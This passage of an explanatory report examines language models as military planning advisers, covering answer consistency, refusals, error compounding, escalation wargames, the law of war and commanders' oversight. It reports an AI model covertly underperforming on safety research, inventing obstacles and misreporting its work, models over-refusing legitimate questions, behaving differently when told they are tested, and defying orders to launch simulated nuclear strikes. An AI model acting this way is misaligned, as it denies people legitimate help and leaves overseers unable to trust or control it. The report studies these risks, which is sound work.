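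The answers from all five models varied far more than rewording could explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. Two GPT-4 answers, a pair that scored 0.73, both recommended going to the United Nations. But one also advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for the time being, while the other advised spending $200 million on automated defences for the task force and letting crews use non-lethal force. Replacing the countries' names with colours made little difference for most models. Answers varied less when the researchers asked about a specific incident, a misfire from an American ship, perhaps because there were fewer sensible responses.

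Lowering the temperature to 0.2 reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it. At a temperature of 0, the OpenAI models still gave answers that differed in substance when the researchers reworded the request in 20 ways without changing its meaning. The variation was about the same as at 0.2, or smaller for GPT-4. The paper's abstract suggests that equivalent prompts can cause more inconsistency than random sampling does, but in the detailed results, the larger effects came from prompts that also changed the crisis, the countries or the model's role. Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge that such changes might reasonably alter the advice.

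Variation is not always a fault, because planners want three distinguishable courses of action. Two human staffs would also disagree, though the study did not include human staffs for comparison. The score does not measure whether the advice is good, and it can miss a small change that matters. "Blow up the bridge at 05:50" and "blow up the bridge at 06:50" are almost the same text, but by 06:50 the column would have crossed. The five models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores do not describe current models.

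A headquarters can run a similar test on its own model. It could ask about the bridge 20 times in different words and have ordinary software extract which unit goes where and when from each answer. If 18 answers recommend blocking the bridge, the advice is at least stable. If they split ten to ten, an officer who asks only once is equally likely to get either recommendation. On one machine that takes a minute per answer, the test would take 20 of the 30 minutes available, so it is better to run it before the battle or on many machines at once.

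Disagreement between answers can also be a sign of hallucination, because a model that has high uncertainty about a detail may generate a different one each time. Agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy, since all 20 answers may use the same wrong load limit. Setting the temperature to 0 makes the system look more consistent but leaves it sensitive to how the officer phrases the question.

### Refusals

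Some legitimate military questions get no useful answer because developers train commercial models to refuse to help with violence, and an army engineer's question about demolishing a bridge resembles a saboteur's. The engineer can see the refusal and turn to a manual, but this takes time. An update can also change what a model refuses, so a headquarters could find that a new version refuses a question that the old one answered. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after they had become easier to manipulate.

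Some developers therefore tune small models for military users. EdgeRunner AI, an American company, builds such models that can run without a network. To reduce refusals, developers can train a model further on military questions paired with full answers, or find and suppress the internal activity that accompanies refusals. Either method may weaken the model's other abilities.

A low refusal rate therefore does not by itself show that the tuning worked. Suppose a general model refuses 30 of 100 legitimate questions and answers 63 of the other 70 correctly. A tuned model refuses one and answers 80 of the other 99 correctly. The tuned model gives 17 more right answers, but it also gives 19 wrong ones instead of 7. It may be the worse model if the staff could have looked up the answers to the refused questions and would have believed the wrong answers. A tuned model must also still be able to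 reply that the documents do not contain a bridge's load limit, which is different from refusing to discuss bridges.

### Covert underperformance

Training that penalises only open refusals might also teach a model to hide its reluctance. OpenAI reported a case of hidden reluctance on 4 November 2026. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, dates the discovery to 20 August. Staff had noticed that when they used GPT-6 Astra for AI safety research, it dropped working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project stalled for days until the researcher switched to another model.

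OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. Astra, which was not told what the graded items were, completed about 10% of them in the safety versions and about 16% in the capabilities versions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

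Open refusals explain little of the gap. It was still 5 percentage points without them, and 4.7 after OpenAI also removed the cases in which Astra's written reasoning included a decision to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every case in which Astra's written reasoning included even a brief ethical doubt. This links the doubts to the poor work but does not prove that they caused it, since the tasks that raised doubts may also have been harder.

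In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes Marcus Williams as saying there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. Williams's simpler explanation is that the model treats safety research tasks as suspect but avoids refusing openly. The gap grew during reinforcement learning. IT之家 reports that one automated grader used in training rated covert underperformance above both open refusal and complete work in certain tests, though OpenAI could not establish that this caused the underperformance.

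The finding matters for military advice because planning a battle raises ethical doubts more often than most office work does. Suppose a model writes three plans but puts less work into the artillery plan because shelling the road raises ethical doubts. That plan has no alternative firing position and only a vague estimate of ammunition. The commander compares it with two thorough plans and rejects it as militarily weak, without knowing the reason for its flaws. A headquarters has good reason to tell its model to be careful about civilians, but doing so might make the problem worse. When OpenAI's developers told Astra to be careful, the gap grew by half.

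OpenAI's experiment tested coding rather than COAs, so it does not show that this happens in a command post. The effect appeared in one model but not in its predecessor, and ChatGPT on GenAI.mil started with a different model, GPT-5.4 Terra. Many of the tasks that Astra had trouble with were specific to safety research, such as training a model to evade its monitors. Even under the more favourable framing, Astra completed only 16% of the items, so the gap might be different on tasks that it can mostly finish.

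An army could use OpenAI's method to test for the effect. It could give the model the same routing problem twice, described once as moving relief trucks over a river before a flood and once as moving tanks over it before an attack, and grade both answers against the same hidden list. Road capacity, timings and fuel would be identical, so a consistent difference in quality would have to come from the framing.

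Inaccurate reporting is a wider problem with recent models. OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, partly because the model did not always accurately disclose what it had and had not done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models, which it did release, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from their reports. At the bridge, a model might replace a missing engineers' file with a guess and not report that the file was missing.

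### Ten steps at 98%

Small error rates add up over the many steps of a plan. If a plan needs ten steps, each is right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole plan is right is 0.98^10, or about 82%. In the Air Force's scheme, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. At 98% per step, all 13 would be right about 77% of the time. For a ten-step plan to be right 98% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.8% of the time.

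The 82% figure is correct only if errors are independent, meaning that an error in one step makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. This is doubtful when all the steps use the same map and reports. If each of the ten steps spoils 2% of plans, the share of correct plans must lie between 80%, if no two steps ever fail on the same plan, and 98%, if all ten always fail together. The 82% figure is therefore close to the worst case.

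But a higher average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose reports are clear on nine mornings out of ten, and every step is right on those mornings. On the tenth, the reports conflict and each step is right only 80% of the time. Each step is still right 98% of the time overall, and 91% of plans are now right. But when the reports conflict, only 11% of plans (0.8^10) are right. A test that consists mostly of clear mornings would make the system look better than the simple calculation suggests, even though it would usually fail on the mornings when staff need it most.

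Errors can also spread from one step to the next. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes how the Air Force linked three tools from different companies in May 2026. The first identified what was on the battlefield, the second matched weapons or other capabilities to it, and the third wrote courses of action. One officer said the crew completed five or six taskings in the time one used to take, but the Air Force was still analysing the data. If the first tool in such a chain mistakes decoy trucks for tanks, the other two can work perfectly and still produce a useless plan. The spread of an error doesn't reduce the share of flawless plans, because the plan was already wrong after the first step, but it makes a flawed plan much worse.

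If checks between the steps caught and corrected half of the errors, each step would be right 99% of the time. Assuming the steps are independent, all ten would then be right 90% of the time instead of 82%. On the confused morning, the same checks would raise the share of correct plans from 11% to only 35%.

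## Whether the advice escalates conflict or breaks the law of war

A plan can have its facts and timing right and still start a wider war. Suppose the system offers the brigade a fourth plan, to shell the column's fuel depot, which lies just across the border of a country that has stayed out of the fighting. The guns can reach the depot, and the tanks would soon run out of fuel, but the attack would also bring that country into the war against the brigade's side.

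Escalation is a move to more violence or a more severe kind of it, such as from threats to shooting or from conventional to nuclear weapons. Aggressiveness is a readiness to attack, and a commander may rightly want it. Shelling thirty tanks on the road is aggressive, but it doesn't escalate the conflict if both armies have been shelling each other for weeks, and it may prevent a longer battle later. Studies that count forceful choices therefore measure behavior that is only sometimes a fault, since the commander may have asked for it.

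Whether advice is legal is a separate question from whether it escalates a conflict. Deliberately firing one shell at a field hospital adds little to the violence of a war, but it clearly breaks the law.

### The experiments of 2024

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models run fictional countries. In each simulation, eight nations, all run by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and another model summarised the consequences. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three starting situations (no incident, an invasion and a cyberattack), for a total of 150 simulations.

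They sorted the actions into levels 1 to 6 and scored level *x* as 2^*x* − 4. De-escalation scores −2, a status-quo action 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. A nation that takes one de-escalation action, one posturing action and one non-violent escalation action in a day scores −2 + 4 + 12 = 14. The weights are a judgment, and with them a nation needs fourteen de-escalation actions to cancel one violent escalation.

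These are the results for the situation with no starting incident:

| Model | Violent, non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.21% | 20.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.6% | 0.20% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |

GPT-4-Base is GPT-4 without the later training to follow instructions and avoid harm, so nobody would normally deploy it. The table also shows a weakness of the score, which adds up actions. GPT-4 never attacked anyone, but it scored twice as high as Llama 2, which did, because GPT-4 took about three times as many actions.

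All five models escalated at the start, and none showed significant de-escalation over the 14 days. In some runs, escalation scores jumped by more than half in a single day, in no pattern the researchers could predict. The researchers suggest that the models were trained on literature that discusses how wars escalate far more than how they de-escalate, but they did not test this.

No people played that game, so it provides no human baseline. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts, who formed 48 teams. Each team advised the American president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan, where Chinese militia boats faced a US carrier group. In the first move, the teams proposed rules for opening fire and for using a new AI weapon. The second move began after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o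 played the same game separately, each simulating teams of six advisers. The researchers ran 80 games for each set-up.

The experts and the models could choose among 21 actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two models to open fire on the Chinese boats, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let the AI weapon pick targets.

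Lamparth and colleagues also measured aggressiveness, defined as the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones, and found that it depended on the format. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote out a discussion among the six advisers before choosing, their choices became more aggressive and closer to the experts'. With longer discussions, GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts. Later papers often oversimplify this study by citing it as proof that models are more warlike than people.

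The researchers described all six advisers as strict pacifists in some games and as aggressive sociopaths in others, but the models' choices did not change significantly. If a staff had asked one of these models to play a reckless enemy commander in a war game, it might therefore have made ordinary choices instead of reckless ones.

### What newer models do

All those models are now obsolete. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, newer models that are no longer the best available. Each model played the leader of a nuclear-armed state against another model or a copy of itself. Every turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a chosen action with a more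 violent one to simulate an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one. The 21 games had 329 turns in total.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Went at least as far as threatening strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, and strategic ones for the enemy's homeland. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same percentage for threats, which makes the result sound milder than it was.

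The figures for all-out war need the opposite correction, because in two of the three cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower step and the accident rule raised it to the maximum. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a blog post, uses this result in a deliberately suspicious headline to show how easily an accurate report of the study can mislead. Accidents occurred in 86% of games, so some of the tactical strikes may also have been unintended.

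No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. At most, models returned to the starting position. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline (a fixed last turn). Payne points out that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference. The result still matters for a command post, because the officer at the bridge has half an hour and will probably mention that limit in the request.

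Models look much more restrained when asked for a single recommendation. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 76 crisis scenarios and had eight models advise a nuclear-armed state on each. The five options were no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear force. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Nuclear threats and use together made up between 8% of answers (ERNIE 4.5) and 23% (GLM-4.7).

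The 2% is a share of answers and the 95% is a share of games, so the two figures are closer than they look. An average game in Payne's study had about 16 turns, or about 31 choices between the two sides. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as an opponent who also escalates and a game that one side has to win.

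People also escalate in these simulations. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six recent models with groups of graduate students in the same four political simulations. In the three that had a second round, both the students and the models moved to more severe actions. Gemini and Claude escalated most, while ChatGPT changed little. A rise in severity may therefore be a reasonable response to a worsening crisis, and without human players for comparison, researchers cannot distinguish that from a tendency specific to models.

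Another danger is that a model disobeys orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a study by Xu and colleagues in which some of the 12 models launched nuclear strikes in simulations, in defiance of a supervisor's orders. Better reasoning ability did not prevent this. Such disobedience would be far more serious in an agent with access to the guns than in a planning assistant that can only draft, where the result would be a bad plan.

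### Distinction and proportionality

Distinction is the rule that armed forces may attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. A bridge becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. With thirty enemy vehicles half an hour away, the brigade's bridge very likely qualifies. A month later, with the front a hundred kilometres further east, it may be a civilian object again. Military writers call such objects dual-use, although the law has no category between military and civilian.

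Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Shelling a tank column on an empty road raises no proportionality problem. If the column is driving through a village, the commander has to weigh the expected harm to people in the houses against the value of stopping the tanks there instead of two kilometres later. The rule doesn't specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify. Whether an attack complies depends on what its planners could expect beforehand.

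A third rule, precaution, requires planners to do what is feasible to reduce civilian harm. At the bridge this might mean waiting two minutes for a bus to cross.

The American armed forces quantify part of this with the non-combatant casualty value, which is the number of civilian deaths that planners expect from a strike. A strike above a certain threshold needs approval at the highest level, but the threshold does not determine whether the strike is lawful. The threshold was reportedly 30 in Iraq in 2003 and 35 in Afghanistan in 2008.

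### Counting strikes on civilians

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* uses these ideas to compare GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Its author, Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute, adapted the game that Rivera and colleagues had built. Six anonymous nations fought an air war over 14 turns, and each could take three actions per turn from a list of 30. Five of these were strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model and used four measures:

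- The civilian target rate is the average number of strikes on civilian targets per simulation. Any number above zero indicates a breach of distinction.
- The dual-use target rate is the same count for dual-use targets, which may be lawful but need careful checks.
- The mean simulated casualty value is the average number of expected civilian deaths per civilian or dual-use strike.
- The maximum simulated casualty value takes the worst such strike in each simulation and averages these.

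| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Mean casualty value, turns 1–4 | Mean casualty value, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one-third | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | about one-sixth | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

Six nations taking three actions on each of 14 turns can take up to 252 actions. If they picked from the list at random, about 42 of these would be strikes on civilian targets. All three models therefore avoided such targets strongly but not completely, and a staff would find even one hospital in a list of proposed targets alarming. Only Llama and Gemini differed significantly from each other in the number of civilian strikes. Dual-use strikes were much more common, and the models did not differ significantly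 in how often they chose them.

The casualty values are rough estimates, although they are reported with decimals. Drinkall averaged the death tolls of three real attacks on each type of target and used that average for every such strike, so a bridge on a supply route always counts as 5 deaths and a residential city as 221. Two strikes on bridges and one on a railway station, which counts as 30, give a mean of (5 + 5 + 30) / 3, or about 13. The values don't account for the time of day or any warning to civilians. A strike on a military airbase gets no value, even if there is a town beside the runway. The rise during the simulations therefore shows that the models moved on to types of target with higher assigned death tolls.

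None of the four measures tests proportionality, because that would require an estimate of military advantage, which the benchmark lacks. A model could score well by avoiding a dual-use port whose destruction would have ended the war. The list of available actions probably also affected the results. Half were strikes, which Drinkall admits may have encouraged the models to attack.

Drinkall also looked for regional bias by setting the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Civilian strikes did not differ significantly between regions, but there were a few differences in dual-use strikes. Gemini ordered 82% more of them in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, and Llama ordered 48% more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. With only ten simulations per model in each region, the study could easily have missed a moderate bias.

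Jensen and colleagues found much larger differences when they changed the country the model was advising. Averaged over the eight models, nuclear options made up 31% of the recommendations to North Korea and about 10% of those to the United States. This is consistent with Drinkall's result, because his nations had no real names and only the location changed. The difference is not necessarily bias, because some states openly threaten early nuclear use, as Pakistan does to deter a conventional attack, and good advice to such a state might reflect that.

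### From the game to the command post

Most of these games had the model lead a country and decide whether to fight, which no command post would ask it to do. A brigade's planning assistant would advise on how to fight a war that has already begun, and it would have no nuclear option. The advisers in Lamparth's wargame and Jensen's benchmark come closer, since they only recommend, but they still advise a government. None of the studies tested advice to a battalion or brigade. At that level, the nearest equivalents to using nuclear weapons would be firing across a border, breaching a dam or using a weapon that a higher headquarters has reserved for itself, and a model might be more or less cautious about these.

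Rivera's and Payne's games were also unusual because every side was a language model, so each model's escalation gave the others a reason to escalate. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) calls it a "category error" to treat games without people as wargames, because wargames exist to study how humans think. That is a good argument against using Payne's results to predict a real nuclear crisis, but a weaker one against using them to study the models, which is what matters to an army that wants to install one.

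A model may also act differently if its input looks like a game or a test. Rivera and colleagues did not tell the models that they were in a simulation, and told them that their actions would have real consequences, but nations called Red and Purple are a strong hint that the scenario is not real. A model might play to win in a game and be more careful in a real war, or it might behave well only because the prompt looks like an ethics test.

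There is evidence for the second possibility. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including several from 2026, how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The questions varied five factors, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, and produced 12,800 answers. The average score was 20.7. When the prompt began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", the average fell to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. The chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the models without the sentence, while civilian victims had the most influence on 12 with it. This does not explain Payne's results, because the sentence announces a test rather than a game, but it suggests that a model that passes an obvious safety test may give harsher advice in ordinary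 use.

Prompts affect the results in other ways. In Payne's storylines, some leaders faced an opportunity that might never return, and one of the two states had a leader inclined to take risks. In Lamparth's wargame, GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese boats more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. In Jensen's benchmark, adding two sentences, one saying that the state's survival was at stake and one raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, increased DeepSeek's rate of choosing nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points but had no significant effect on five of the eight models.

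This sensitivity to prompts is a reason not to apply any of the percentages to a command post. The risk remains, because a command post's standing instructions, the rules drawn from officers' feedback and the wording of a hurried request could all push the advice towards more force or less. Only tests of a particular system with its own instructions can produce figures that apply to it.

Finally, and most importantly, the games carried out whatever the model chose, whereas in a headquarters the commander can refuse. A commander who sees the plan to shell the depot across the border, or a hospital on a target list, will probably reject it at once. Most of the shocking results in these studies are of this kind, so an attentive commander would catch them.

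In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne responds that models already advise strategists and shape their discussions, even though nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos. An adviser influences a decision by choosing which options to present and how to describe them. Suppose all three of the model's plans for the bridge destroy something, and the model has left out the plan to block the far end with tanks. The commander can reject any of the three but may not notice that the mildest option is missing. Each plan would look reasonable, and none would count as an escalation in any of these studies.

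A headquarters can test before a battle whether the model steers commanders towards force. It could take situations where experienced officers have already agreed on the sensible options, run the same request a hundred times, and count how often the mildest of those options appears among the three plans. If the officers consider blocking the bridge an obvious choice and it appears in only 20 of 100 runs, the model is steering the commander towards force by usually omitting a milder option, even if every plan it offers is lawful.

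## What it takes for a commander to oversee the advice

A commander can refuse any plan the system offers, but this only helps if the commander notices what is wrong with the plan or missing from it. Armed forces use several easily confused terms for the human role in such decisions.

"Human in the loop" means a person must approve the system's output before it takes effect. "Human on the loop" means the system acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. "Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition, but the basic idea is that a person understands the decision well enough, and has enough real choice, for their judgment to affect the outcome. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) quotes a similar standard from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

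Suppose the system recommends blowing up a bridge, and the commander clicks "approve" at 05:52. One commander has called the engineers, asked whether anyone is on the bridge and rejected an artillery plan for a good reason. Another has read only the heading and would have approved any recommendation. Both are humans in the loop, and the log records the same click, but only the first has meaningful control, because that commander would have stopped a bad plan. With a human on the loop, the system might send the order at 05:52 unless somebody cancelled it within a minute, so a commander busy on the radio would approve it by default.

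A human on the loop can have at least as much control as a human in the loop. A commander who spends an hour setting narrow limits for an automatic drone search may exercise more judgment than one who clicks through forty requests.

The usual case for keeping a human in the loop depends on four premises:

1. The commander has time to examine the recommendation.
2. The commander has information that the system did not select.
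3. The commander can recognise a bad recommendation.
4. The commander is willing to reject it.

If all four are true, the commander's decision is a safeguard against bad advice. If each were true for 80% of bad plans, independently of the others, the commander would stop 0.8^4, or about 41%, of them. Stopping that many is useful, but an army that expects the commander to stop nearly all of them will take risks it should not.

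### Time to check

Software can produce work much faster than people can check it. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads US Army Cyber Command, said in October that an AI agent had done in two days what took an analytics support officer six months (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). His figure came without measurements. If it is right, and checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, an officer would need about 13 working days to check the agent's two days of work.

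The commander at the bridge can read three 200-word plans in about three minutes. Opening the engineers' file, calling the tank company and asking the drone crew to look again could take another twenty minutes, and the column is half an hour away.

Better tools could shorten some of these checks. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) notes that current command platforms have no built-in simulation for exploring courses of action during an operation, and describes a tool under development for NGC2 that would provide one. If the engineers need 40 minutes to reach the bridge, a quick simulation could reveal the problem before the commander approves the demolition.

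Checking the advice takes attention as well as time. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip checking a machine's advice when they have a lot on their minds. A commander who is following two radio channels and a casualty report may not open the engineers' file even with ten free minutes.

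### Information the system did not select

If the commander checks a plan against the system's own map, the check may miss a mistake that appears in both. A drone crew or an officer who crossed a ford on the planned route last week might provide independent information. Platforms such as NGC2 make independent information scarcer because their shared data removes contradictions between separate systems, which are sometimes the first sign of an error.

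Davidovic argues that agents built on language models make this problem much worse, even if a person approves every strike. Older software for merging sensor data followed rules that engineers had fixed in advance, including rules about when to ask a person. Four features of the newer agents transfer such choices to the software:

- **Initiative:** The agent decides whether it has enough evidence, whether to send a drone for another look and when to consult a person.
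- **Interpretation:** If the drone shows thirty vehicles and a patrol reports "a small convoy", the agent decides whether they have seen the same column.
- **Sub-goals:** The agent breaks "keep the column from crossing" into smaller tasks and reorders them as the situation changes. It might replace "delay the column" with "make the bridge unusable" without anyone having chosen this.
- **Memory:** If vehicles near the ford turned out to be decoys last week, the agent may give less weight to today's report from there.

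A written rule does not fully solve this. If the rule requires the model to refer doubtful cases to the commander, the referrals still depend on which cases the model classifies as doubtful.

Davidovic then sets a modest minimum, which is that human judgment must be part of an ordinary explanation of the outcome. If the brigade shells the wrong column, the main explanation will be how the agent merged the reports, and the commander's click will explain very little. Davidovic concludes that a final human sign-off would be "little more than window-dressing", and that armed forces cannot justify using such agents to merge data or manage battles where lives are at stake, now or in the foreseeable future.

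Davidovic considers three objections. One is that people already exercised their judgment when they designed and tested the agent. Davidovic agrees that people need not decide at every step, but replies that an agent that keeps revising its plan can move so far from anyone's intentions that those intentions no longer explain the result. Another objection is that people can monitor the agent as it works. But the agent processes too much for a person to follow, so a second AI system would have to do the monitoring. People would then be judging whether the monitor works rather than judging the evidence about a target.

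Davidovic answers the remaining objection, that the commander still makes the final decision, by comparing the commander to a prosecutor who relies on a police officer's file. The officer reports that the suspect was seen nearby and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers charging an innocent person, but the main reason for the mistake is what the officer left out.

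This comparison also fits human staffs. Intelligence officers have always chosen which reports a general sees, yet few people conclude that generals do not really command. However, a commander can question an intelligence officer and learn over months that the officer tends to exaggerate, while an agent may behave differently after every update. The argument is much stronger against some designs than others. The brigade keeps its own view of the battle if staff officers still read the incoming reports and use the assistant only for drafting, but loses it if an agent reads everything and displays only a finished picture. Davidovic's main example of a platform that merges battlefield data is Anduril's Lattice, and Davidovic acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a language-model agent at its centre.

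Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic and recommends, among other things, control software with parts that no language model interprets. In the bridge example, ordinary code could list every report that the agent received but did not use in its plans. A report about the ford would appear on the list even if the model had classified it as irrelevant.

### Recognising bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to miss a danger because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

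*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm that the researchers described as thoroughly tested or still in testing. After seeing the advice, they could change their answer.

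Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about the technology. A one-day introduction to AI might therefore make officers more trusting without making them better at spotting errors, but the researchers did not test this, since they measured people's existing background and did not train anyone. Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

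In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier study who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and civilians in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, AI background and skill at the task.

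Both groups seemed to reject correct advice much more often, in about 44% and 45% of rounds. Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was more common than automation bias, but the count behind this conclusion is doubtful. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about four-ninths of them, or about 524 rounds. They count 516, nearly as many, so they seem to have included rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who kept a correct answer in those rounds was not rejecting the advice.

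Cadets showed less automation bias than civilians, which is encouraging, and military training may be one reason. Another may be that the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. Everyone also had to give an answer before seeing the advice. In a command post, the commander often sees the machine's plan first and has no earlier answer to defend, so these experiments may understate the problem. They also tested people on pictures of aircraft with a guide to the right answer, and no such guide exists for a battle plan.

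*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested something closer to a language-model adviser. In three experiments, 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles, most of them with access to a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. Compared with working without a chatbot, accuracy in the first experiment was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. People's confidence rose in both cases.

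On average, these people gained from the chatbot if it was right more than 37.5% of the time, because 25 × 0.375 equals 15 × 0.625. That supports giving people the tool, but it is a poor reason to rely on them to catch its mistakes, because a safeguard matters only when the advice is wrong, and people then did worse than they would have done alone.

Better models may make people less careful. An officer who has received 200 good plans in a row has little reason to open the engineers' file for the next one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

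A fluent explanation can make bad advice harder to recognise. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people try to change the views of members of the public on British political issues. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition raised agreement with the assigned position by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI raised it by about 13. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

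The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. How strongly people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

A planning assistant is not normally told to win an argument, but COA-GPT's prompt required the model to explain why each of its plans was feasible and suitable, which is a request for persuasive text. Commanders know more about battles than the public does about policy, and the AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. Most of the AI's effect on people's views had faded months later, but the commander at the bridge decides within minutes.

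### Willingness to reject it

A commander may suspect that a plan is bad and still approve it because it seems better than having none. If it is 05:55 and the staff has no alternative, rejecting all three proposed plans means starting again with fifteen minutes left.

Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, even when the results are the same. Commanders may therefore feel safer letting a recommended plan go ahead than overruling it, especially if the log will record that they ignored the software. Kahn and colleagues also warn that an army's own procedures could tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. Horowitz and Kahn give an example from 2003, when standard practice was to leave the Patriot air defence missile system on its automatic settings. Failures in its automated tracking and identification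 contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

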